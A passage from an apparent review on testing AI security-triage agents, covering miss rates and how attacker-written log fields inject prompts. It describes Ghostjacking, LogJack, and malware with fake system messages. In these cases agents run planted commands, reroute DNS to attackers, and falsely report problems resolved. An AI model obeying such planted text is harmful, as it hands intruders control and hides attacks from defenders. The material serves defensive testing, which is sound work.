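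On the same 1,247 alerts with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack-related alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and 99.3% of its dismissals were right. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents. Investigating the invented company's 3,000 daily alerts would cost about $330, compared with roughly $50 for Direct-Prompt.

The debate between the roles probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it correctly prevented a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist wanted to dismiss. In a smaller trial with 54 attack-related alerts, the Strategist alone missed four, and so did the full system. Adding the other roles only reduced false alarms, from five to one.

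The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, tell the Strategist to try other searches when the first ones return little, and warn that a lack of supporting events does not make an alert harmless. A company could give its own agent similar instructions. In the smaller trial, the Strategist alone processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system. The company would still have to measure the effect, because Liu and Gao's instruction also looked effective until they tried it on new cases.

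One reason not to expect a 3.1% miss rate elsewhere is that the result depends heavily on the model. With the same four roles, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 91% of the attack-related alerts. Gemma4 31B missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

The attacks were also unusually easy to tell apart from the harmless activity. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed everything else would have missed 2.2% of the attack-related alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. Such a script would be useless at most companies, where ordinary visitors cause web errors all day. AIDA did worse on the other five attack-related alerts, missing all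 three from service scans and one of the two about administrator rights, which a SOC would least want to miss.

Finally, Tsegai and colleagues tested their remedy on the same alerts that had inspired it, and adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. The Strategist's instructions even include specific advice on reconnaissance and scanning. The researchers also tried AIDA on a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it missed only 1 of 20 attack-related alerts. That is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to rule out a miss rate of 20%.

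### Newer models and other tests

The best evidence so far suggests that a newer model alone isn't enough to stop agents from dismissing real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues' results are for GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when they published. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's newer Gemini 4 in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Gemini 4 dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 of the 59 attack-related alerts (36%). A cheaper model from the previous generation, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, dismissed 31 of the 59. When Canale let Gemini 4 run its own searches, it still dismissed 18 of 46 attack-related alerts. The samples are small and the company is simulated. Canale also ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, so it might miss fewer attacks at a higher one.

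*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. It tested five leading models on logs from 51 scenarios, some attacks and some harmless. Except when the task was to spot stolen data, the models often mistook ordinary activity for an attack, apparently because of unusual file names and large volumes of activity. Larger models were not always better, and changing the instructions sometimes helped one model but hurt another. Whether an agent tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms therefore seems to depend on its whole configuration, and a company cannot infer it from the choice of model alone.

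Newer models also did well when somebody else had already found the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave each model an alert and a recording of the relevant network traffic. In a set with 50 real attacks, GPT-5 caught 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50. Each caught four of five in a second set. These results suggest that the models can usually recognise an attack once they have the evidence. But the test did not measure whether they could find that evidence in a SIEM, the step at which many of the ALERT-BENCH investigations failed.

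Some published scores come from too few alerts to give a good estimate of the miss rate. One prototype by Lazer and colleagues had perfect precision and recall on six synthetic alerts. Even if all six had been attacks, an agent that misses 39% of attacks would still catch all six about one time in 20.

Repeating the same case many times does not help much either. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four models, running each 100 times on the logs of a single attack and 100 times on a harmless period. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, which shows that it is consistent on that attack but not how often it would miss others. It also answered "uncertain" in all 100 harmless runs, so in this test it would not have saved analysts any work.

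Some papers leave out the miss rate or use a familiar term in an unfamiliar way. Wei and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.78 for CORTEX on actionable alerts, but their results table doesn't give recall. F1 combines precision and recall, so an agent that misses many attacks can score the same as one that raises many false alarms. They also report a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, calculated on the alerts that CORTEX dismissed. Taken literally, this would be the share of dismissals that were wrong, so it would measure missed attacks rather than false alarms. A buyer should ask for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, because every other measure can be calculated from them.

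### From missed alerts to missed intrusions

The agent can miss some of the alerts an intruder causes and still catch the intrusion, because it needs to escalate only one of them. If an intruder causes three alerts and the agent has a 40% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, it misses all three 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

But errors are often not independent. If the agent trusts a stolen administrator account, it may dismiss every alert that the account causes. A missing log source can make every search in an investigation come back empty. In the extreme case, the agent misses either all three alerts or none, and the chance of missing the intruder is still 40%.

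ALERT-BENCH gives some idea of how far errors overlap, although it compares five methods on the same alert rather than one method on several alerts. All five methods missed 26 of the 225 attacks, whereas about 9 would be expected if their errors were independent. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have missed only those 26 attacks (11.6%), far fewer than with the best single method, but it would have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

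Canale counted both dismissed alerts and lost attacks, and found that the relation between them depends on the rest of the system. In the simple set-up, Gemini 4 dismissed 36% of the attack-related alerts, which left 31% of the detected attacks with no alert. Repeated alerts hardly helped. In a fuller set-up, the system raised alerts on each account and machine that an attack touched, and fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 then dismissed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but lost none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. In three new simulations, however, it lost 4 of 23.

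A company should therefore count both missed alerts and missed intrusions. It should also record the time between the first alert of each intrusion and the agent's first escalation, because an agent that escalates only the third alert may have given the intruder time to copy the customer database.

### Testing the agent on past cases

A company can measure its agent's miss rate most directly by replaying past alerts whose outcomes it knows. The attacks can come from confirmed incidents and from exercises in which hired testers broke in. The harmless alerts should be ones that someone has checked properly, since analysts also dismiss real attacks. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert and the agent makes the same mistake, a test that relies on the analyst's verdict would count the agent's answer as correct.

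When the agent is tested on a past attack, it must see only what it could have seen at the time. Testers need to remove the analyst's notes and the final verdict, including any copies in a list of similar past cases. They also need to use old versions of threat lists, because an attacker's address that was unknown on the day of the attack may be on every list now. If the logs from that time have expired, the agent's searches will come back empty, and the test will be a poor measure of how it handles fresh alerts. A company that plans to test an agent should therefore start saving the logs around confirmed attacks now.

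The test should use the same model, instructions, tools and read permissions as the real deployment, but the agent should not be able to change anything. Every outcome that closes an alert counts as a dismissal, including "undetermined" and an investigation that ended early. If the company adjusts the agent's instructions during testing, it should do so on older cases and measure the result on newer ones, as Ndichu and colleagues recommend. It should also run each case several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same alert. Canale observed this with Gemini 4 even at the setting meant to make its answers most predictable.

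The company should report the results separately for each type of alert. AIDA's overall miss rate was only 3.1%, but it missed all three alerts from service scans. An agent may also be excellent at assessing phishing emails but poor at assessing suspicious sign-ins, and its average will look good if most of the test cases are phishing emails.

A test needs many attack cases to show that an agent's miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that misses 1% of attacks would therefore get through 300 cases without a miss about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect score on 300 cases shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n cases supports an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate, which is about 5% for 60 cases and 10% for 30. Adding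 harmless cases does not lower this limit, because they don't test whether the agent misses attacks.

The safest approach is to count each intrusion once for each type of alert it caused, rather than counting every alert as a separate case. For example, the 126 directory-guessing alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from the same campaign and look much alike, so an agent that interprets one correctly will probably interpret most of the others correctly.

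Few companies see enough real attacks to measure how often the agent dismisses them. The invented company would see 300 attack-related alerts in 50 days, but those would include all types of attack, and many would come from the same intrusions. If only 0.01% of its alerts were attack-related, it would need 1,000 days to see that many. Simulated attacks can provide some of the missing cases. Anand and colleagues created many of their scenarios with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate known attack techniques. A company can run such tests on a few of its own machines and let its own detection tools raise the alerts, which gives the agent realistic evidence to search. It should report these results separately from those for real attacks, because a scripted technique may be easier to recognise than an intruder who is trying to blend in.

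Past cases also cannot show how the agent will handle a kind of attack the company has never seen. Canale trained a small model on some types of attack and tested it on others. The model wrongly dismissed 11% of alerts from familiar types and 36% from unfamiliar ones. Further training, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts, raised the figure for unfamiliar types to between 43% and 86%. A company can get an idea of this gap by leaving a few types of attack out of the cases it uses to adjust the agent, then measuring the miss rate on those types alone.

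## Testing whether an attacker can cause the wrong decision

Replaying past cases shows how often an agent errs when attackers aren't trying to mislead it. Most of the intruders in those cases were hiding from detection rules and human analysts, and few would have written anything for a language model to read. An intruder who expects an agent can write text aimed at it, so the agent's usual miss rate is a poor guide to how it will handle the alerts that intruder triggers. A company therefore needs a second test, in which people deliberately try to cause wrong decisions.

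### Attackers write much of the evidence

A web browser identifies itself with a short piece of text in every request, and web servers usually copy this text into their logs without checking whether it is true. An attacker can replace the text with a sentence, without a password or access to the company's network. Attackers also choose the web addresses they request, the user names they try, the names they look up in DNS and the subject lines of their emails.

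*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains why logs suit prompt injection better than web pages or documents do. An attacker who hides instructions in a document has to hope that the victim opens it. But a security log records hostile traffic by design, so a single request can carry both the attack and text meant to make it seem less serious.

The agent has to read these fields because they often contain the evidence of an attack. An attempt to inject a command into a database usually shows up in the web address, and password guessing shows up in the attempted user names. If the agent skipped these fields, it would be safe from text planted in them but would miss many of the attacks it is meant to find.

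Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a query separately from the values to search for, so that it never runs the values as commands. A language model receives its instructions, the alert and the search results as one stretch of text. Developers can label some of it as untrusted data, but the labels are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the labelled text only as data.

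*Read Between The Logs* (Matan, 2025) describes a planted-text attack on a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers. Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, put instructions in the browser identifier of a web request. The instructions took effect when a defender used a feature that explains a log entry.

Logging software shortens, drops and rewrites text, so not every attacker-written field reaches a SIEM intact. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour, catalogues which fields survive in a working SIEM and then checks which of those can steer an agent. It lists four possible results: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never reach a conclusion, and tool calls that the attacker directs.

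### How planted text changes verdicts

Pandey and Bhujang measured how planted text affected the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated logs of password guessing, database attacks and other hostile activity, and planted text in one attacker-written field of each log. They used four styles of text: a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's format or of a finished verdict, and a command made to look like encoded data.

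The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response, under one of four levels of defence. The weakest pasted the logs into the request. The second labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the labels and made the model choose from a few fixed answers. In total, there were 48 combinations, each with 120 malicious logs.

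The table gives the average success rate of all four styles and the rate of the most successful style for each task.

| Defence | Average, all styles and tasks | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
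| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Blunt commands never led the model to classify a malicious log as harmless, whatever the defence. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers train models to resist such phrases. False claims of authority led the model to classify 68% of malicious logs as harmless when there was no defence.

The averages understate the danger because half of the combinations used blunt or encoded commands, which nearly always failed, and an attacker would use whatever works. Against the best attack on each task, the phrase filter and the fixed answers worked about equally well, and no defence brought the attack's success rate below 17% on any task.

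Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence, imitating the log's format led the agent 96% of the time to write a summary that left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. None of these summaries contained an explicit "harmless" label, so software that checks only for wrong labels would have missed all of them. An analyst who uses the agent's summary to decide whether to check the logs would have had little reason to check them.

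The study covers one model and uses synthetic logs, and the model couldn't run searches. An agent that can search might find evidence that contradicts the planted text, but it might also retrieve more planted text.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research and compared it with the real model. The simulation predicted that blunt commands would make the undefended classifier suppress 92% of malicious logs, but the real model suppressed none. A company that tested its agent only with the best-known attacks would make the opposite mistake, judging the agent safe because it resisted them all.

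Larger models in commercial use can also be vulnerable. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's because the aims and measures differ.

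Karanjai and colleagues call the attack passive because the text sits in storage until an analyst asks the model about those logs. An attacker could therefore plant it well before the intrusion it is meant to hide. The attack still worked 76.4% of the time when the text was split across several log entries. Each fragment looks harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time, but the model processes the entries together.

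Filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output together reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. The remaining risk depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the agent to take one harmful action needs to succeed only once, and would have a 58% chance of doing so in ten independent attempts. An intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the agent to wrongly dismiss every alert they cause. For three alerts, the chance would be 0.06% if the errors were independent, but that is unlikely if the intruder puts the same text in all three.

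### Malware written for AI analysts

Criminals and spies have started to put such text in their malware. Check Point Research (2025) described an early sample, possibly an experiment, that contained a command to any AI model examining it. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and detected the attempted prompt injection.

*macOS.Gaslight*, by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, describes a more elaborate sample from 2026. This program for Apple computers steals saved browser data and passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. They imitate the format an automated analysis tool might use for its own messages, so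 the model may mistake them for real faults in its session.

The messages seem designed to make the model abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. A company that tests only for wrong verdicts could miss this, because the agent may not give a verdict at all. The attacker succeeds if the SOC closes unfinished cases along with the harmless ones, but gains little if it sends them to an analyst.

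SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. The sample is therefore evidence only that attackers expect AI systems to read their malware and think it's worth trying to mislead them.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong actions

An attacker can do more by misleading an agent that can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to find and fix faults. They are not security agents, but they work in much the same way, searching logs, forming a theory and acting on it. An attacker can easily plant text in such logs, because programs often record the input that made them fail.

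Shah wrote 32 texts and planted each in a log. Each text contained a harmful command, such as one that grants an account more privileges or downloads and runs a program. Another 10 logs contained ordinary errors and no attack. Each of eight models worked through every log five times, for a total of 160 trials per model with planted text and 50 without. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could do damage.

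The results below come from agents that Shah had told they could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one when no text was planted | Noticed the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
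| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Detecting an attack did not always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in most trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. It ran no dangerous commands in the 50 trials without planted text, so the text probably caused most of those 31 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

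The column for logs without planted text matters as much as the others. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so a tester who looked only at its 15.6% rate under attack would have wrongly blamed the attacker.

As in Pandey and Bhujang's study, plausible planted text worked more often than blunt text. GPT-4o resisted one obvious planted command in all five trials, but ran another in all five when it looked like a step from the company's own repair manual. An agent meant to find and apply fixes has good reason to follow such text, which makes this weakness hard to train away.

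Telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out fixes made a large difference. Seven of the eight models then ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Such an instruction is worth adding, but it gives less assurance than removing the permission.

### How Ghostjacking works

In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet Security demonstrated how much one planted text can affect. It presented an attack called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The attack's best-known version uses Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to websites and manages DNS for many of them.

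The attacker plants text in the browser identifier of a request that Cloudflare's firewall will recognise as hostile, then sends the request to the company's website. The firewall blocks the request and records it, including the planted text. Later, an employee asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the planted text looks like the output of a security scanner that has found a fault in the company's DNS settings.

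The agent has one connection for reading Cloudflare's logs and another for changing Cloudflare's settings. It uses the second to "repair" the fault, and the new settings send the company's web visitors and email to the attacker's servers. It then tells the employee the problem is resolved. The attacker can now read incoming mail, which would include password-reset messages for many other services.

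The firewall blocks the request as it should, and the agent uses only permissions the company gave it, so no security control fails in the usual sense. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), says that once an agent can both read a security log and change production systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

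Tenet showed two other versions. One uses Datadog, a monitoring service whose customers put a key in their websites' public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. An attacker can use that key to file a fake urgent alert that includes a harmful "fix". The other targets Sentry, an error-tracking service with its own AI agent, Seer. The attacker files a false error report, Seer adopts the proposed fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that consults Seer then runs the fix. The coding agent may receive only the recommendation from Seer, a tool it trusts, and never the attacker's text. A SOC that passes cases from a triage agent to an investigating agent could have the same weakness.

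### What Tenet demonstrated and what it estimated

Tenet sells protection against agents that behave this way, so it gains if the problem looks widespread. Its demonstrations are stronger evidence than its estimates of how many companies are exposed.

Tenet demonstrated the DNS takeover with an agent in Cursor, a code editor. It also tried the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, in SecurityWeek, quotes Tenet as saying that this attack worked nine times out of ten. *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Tenet had set up Claude Code as Cloudflare recommends. None of the press reports mentions criminals harming a company through the Cloudflare attack.

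There is some evidence that a related attack works at real companies. In June 2026, Tenet filed fake error reports through Sentry and reported that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. If that is right, some companies let their agents run code because of an error report that anyone could have written.

There is much less evidence for the exposure figures. SC Media reports that Tenet identified 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Antipov explains that Tenet extrapolated from 73 public items linked to those 48 to reach a figure of more than 15,000 organisations. Forkast also repeats an estimate that 27% of the Fortune 1000 are exposed. These are guesses about how many companies have connected their agents in this way, and don't measure how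 many have been attacked.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure may come from its report that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a Cloudflare customer is exposed to the DNS attack only if it has an agent that reads the firewall's logs and can change its DNS settings. Tenet found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys that would let an attacker plant text, but the attack works only if an agent reads that text and acts on it.

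A company can judge its own risk without these estimates by checking whether any one agent, or any chain of agents, both reads text from outsiders and can change something important.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 passed one test and failed the other

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in 160 LogJack trials, but it reportedly complied in nine of ten Ghostjacking trials. Differences between the tests can explain this gap, which is too large to be due to chance. Even if Tenet ran only ten trials, the true success rate of its attack is probably above 55%, while Shah's results put the rate for the LogJack texts below about 2%.

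One difference is what each test counts. Shah counted a success only if the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. In Tenet's attack, the planted text reports a fault and the agent makes a change to fix it. In LogJack, a harmful command that the agent wrote itself would have counted only towards the 19.4%, not the 0%. A DNS change might not have counted at all, because Shah's list of dangerous commands covers permissions, network access rules, stored data and credentials but doesn't mention DNS.

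The attackers also worked differently. Shah wrote one set of texts and used it on all eight models. Tenet told SecurityWeek that it used one AI agent to attack another and revised the wording after each refusal until the target complied. It isn't clear whether Tenet did this for the Cloudflare attack. If it did, the nine-in-ten success rate is for the best wording it found and excludes the many failed attempts before it.

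The models also ran in different software with different instructions and tools. Shah's agent was a general assistant that could run any command, whereas Tenet's had a tool for changing Cloudflare settings, and the employee had asked it to look at firewall events. Claude Code can ask for approval in some configurations, but the press reports don't say whether it did so for the DNS change.

The two results are compatible. LogJack's 0% shows that Sonnet 4.6 resists a fixed set of planted commands, while Tenet's nine in ten suggests that a persistent attacker can find text that gets through. A buyer whose supplier quotes a score like LogJack's should ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, and whether they counted every harmful action or only the planted one.

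### The limits of input filters

Cloud providers sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before it reaches a model. Shah ran the LogJack texts through several of them. Microsoft's filter caught only the most obvious of the 32 texts, and Google's caught none. An open-source filter also caught one, and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's never examined the logs because it did not inspect what an agent's tools return.

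When Shah removed the surrounding log entries, all the filters that examined the logs recognised the same planted texts. Shah concludes that timestamps, error codes and program names make the planted text look like normal operations. Shah reported this to Google, which replied that such bypasses were outside its reward programme for security flaws. It would be unwise to rely on a filter as a security boundary if its maker does not treat it as one.

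Filters that look for known wording are even easier to avoid. Tenet says Sentry responded to the June attack by blocking the specific text Tenet had used in its tests, so an attacker only has to reword it. Shah also cites research by Zhan and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them.

A filter can also do harm by removing evidence. If it deletes part of a web address that looks like an instruction, it may also delete the attack. It is safer to keep the original text where an analyst can read it and to send the alert to a person whenever the filter finds an apparent instruction. Ordinary web browsing would not normally produce text addressed to an AI system, so such text is a good sign that the sender is hostile.

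Filters are still useful because they stop simple attacks with little effort. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, adding the phrase filter cut the success rate of the best attack on summaries from 75% to 35%. But a competent attacker will find a way past the filter, so a company should measure what its agent does when that happens.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Models appear to be improving. The blunt commands used in most early research now fail against even a small model. In LogJack, the two Claude models never downloaded and ran a program from a planted text, while the other six all did at least some of the time. Shah ran these tests in April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

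Still, a stronger model isn't always safer. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 8.8% of the planted commands, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 ran none. Attackers also benefit from better models, which can write more plausible text and try more variations. Tenet's agent reworded its attack after each refusal without human help.

Some planted text contains no instructions. An intruder might name a malicious program after the company's backup software, or use a user name that suggests an approved security test. A model that ignored every instruction in the logs could still be misled, because its job includes judging such claims. Liu and Gao's models showed this weakness when they accepted false notes that a safety check was present. A better model can compare the claim with a record that the attacker can't write to, such as the schedule of approved tests. Without access to such a record, even the most capable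 model can't determine who wrote the text.

Finally, an attacker can keep trying. If a model complied with only one planted text in 1,000, an attacker who sent 1,000 different requests would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Requests to a public website cost almost nothing, and a blocked one attracts little attention among the many that scanners send every day. So better models can make wrong verdicts rarer, but they don't make it safe to give an agent that reads attackers' text the power to change DNS settings.

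### Finding out which fields reach the model

The defender's test starts by tracing which text from outsiders reaches the model. A tester puts a different harmless code word in each field an outsider controls, such as a browser identifier, failed user name, web address, email subject, or file name. The tester then searches for the code words in the exact text the model receives. Checking a SIEM's search page is not enough, because the agent may receive a field the page hides, or a shortened version of one it displays.

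Attacker-written text can reach an agent by several routes that are easy to miss. The agent may read the contents of a suspicious file, a support ticket that quotes an outsider's message, or public records about who owns a web address. It may also read another agent's report or an analyst's note on an earlier case, either of which can repeat an attacker's text. Ordinary code can collect the evidence, as in the service that Cloudflare (2026) describes, where collection is separate from the model and analysts receive the recommendations. Using code makes the searches more predictable, but any attacker-written text in the evidence still reaches the model.

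The tracing often gives quick results. If a field's code word never reaches the agent, the company can leave that field out of the attack test until the logging changes. If a field reaches the agent but the agent doesn't need it, the company can remove it.

### Finding out which decisions the text can change

The tester then goes through the company's list of decisions and tries to change each one. The table gives some starting points.

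| Decision | Where to plant the text | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alert | Browser identifier, attempted user name, text of a command | The agent dismisses an alert that it otherwise escalates |
| Summarise an incident | Web address, email body | The summary leaves out the attack or plays it down |
| Complete an investigation | Contents of a suspicious file | The agent stops early or gives no verdict, and the alert closes |
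| Isolate a machine or block an address | File name, email body, error message | The agent acts against a target that the tester chose |
| Silence a detection rule | Repeated alerts, ticket comments | The agent proposes an exception that would cover a real attack |
| Change a firewall, DNS or sign-in policy | Blocked requests, error reports | The agent attempts any change that the task did not call for |

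Each test case should run twice, once with the planted text and once without. Otherwise the tester can't tell manipulation from an ordinary error, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. For triage, the tester should compare the two miss rates. If the agent dismisses 5% of attack-related alerts without the planted text and 30% with it, an attacker can make the agent six times as likely to dismiss such an alert.

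Testers should run the tests on a copy of the deployment that intercepts commands, as Shah did, and record every action the agent attempts. Someone has to read the summaries, because a search for the word "harmless" would miss most of the damage. If the agent notices the planted text, the tester should also check whether it escalated the alert, because an agent that mentions an attempted manipulation in its report and then closes the case has still let the attacker through.

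The planted texts should include false claims of authority, imitations of the company's own formats, plausible repair advice and text split across several entries, with only a few blunt commands for comparison. Testers should also see the agent's replies and revise their texts in response. Real attackers seldom see a SOC's internal reports, but they can buy the same product or rent the same model and practise on that.

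### How many trials to run, and when to repeat them

As with replayed attacks, the number of different texts matters more than the number of runs. LogJack's 160 trials per model used only 32 different texts. If a model resisted every attack, the rule of thumb for past cases would give an upper limit of about 9% on the share of similar texts that would work. The limit would be about 2% if the 160 trials were independent.

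For triage, a reasonable start is to test 60 different planted texts five times each, spread over the types of alert that an attacker would most want to hide. If none succeeds, probably fewer than about 5% of similar texts would work. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per investigation, the 300 runs would cost about $33, as would the matching runs without planted text, but the testers' time will cost far more.

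For a decision such as changing DNS, one successful attack is enough to show that the agent is unsafe to leave alone. Rewording the agent's instructions until the attack text stops working proves little, since the next attacker may use a different text. Even if 300 different texts all failed, that would only rule out success rates above about 1%, and an attacker can easily send thousands of requests. No practical number of trials can therefore show that the agent is safe to make these decisions alone.

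A company should repeat the whole test whenever the model changes, including when a supplier replaces it without being asked. If instructions, tools, permissions or log sources change, the company should retest the decisions the change could affect. It should also keep every attack text that has ever succeeded and rerun them all after each change, because an update can bring back an old weakness. Someone should write new texts each time as well, because an agent that resists the old ones may only have learned to recognise their wording.

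## Deciding which decisions the agent may take alone

Once a company knows what its agent decides, how often it is wrong and which errors an attacker can cause, it has to choose which decisions need a person's approval. Approval catches some errors, but it also takes time, which an intruder can use. Security professionals disagree about whether the errors or the delay is the greater risk.

### The case for autonomy

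Supporters of autonomy argue that intruders now move faster than people can approve a response. A common measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. According to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), the EDR maker CrowdStrike reported an average of 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, the fastest of which took 27 seconds.

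Attackers can steal data soon after they break in. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 investigations. In the fastest 25% of intrusions, attackers started taking data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. In a later report on threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that tricks employees over the phone and, in one case, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

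AI agents may make attacks faster still. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. In July 2026, an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

SOCs are usually slower than this. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. An alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took another 75. The medians were 23 and about 45 minutes, which still add up to more than an hour.

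Supporters also point out that nobody reads many of the alerts, so without an agent no one would decide what to do about them. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to have put customer data or the business at risk. The Hacker News (2026) gives an estimate that an average organisation gets about 450,000 alerts a year and fails to investigate about 54 real threats among them, or about one a week.

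Most of the people who make this case sell the kind of product they recommend. Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs. Google sells security agents, and a Google Cloud executive in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) calls human approval "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Aubley, who runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous response, says in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that it is time to take AI off the leash.

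Some buyers agree, and they have less reason to exaggerate. Vodafone's security chief told the same conference that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution for large operations. PayPal's security chief said the company had already removed people from some decisions, but only where confidence was high.

### How much the speed figures prove

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) is the best critique of the speed argument. It points out that breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and argues that attacks run by AI are still extremely rare. It also argues that companies often lose the most time after the SOC has declared an incident, while other departments discuss what to do. If that discussion takes 30 minutes, the average intruder will beat the response even if an agent sorts the alert in milliseconds.

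MalwareTech's claim that attacks using AI agents are rare dates from September 2026 and may not last. In October, CrowdStrike described four attackers who used AI agents, and said it had already recorded three times as many such intrusions in the second half of the year as in the first. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, gives CrowdStrike's count as 26 in 30 days, which is still few for a company with customers around the world. But whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent matters little for the question of approval, because 29 minutes is short in either case.

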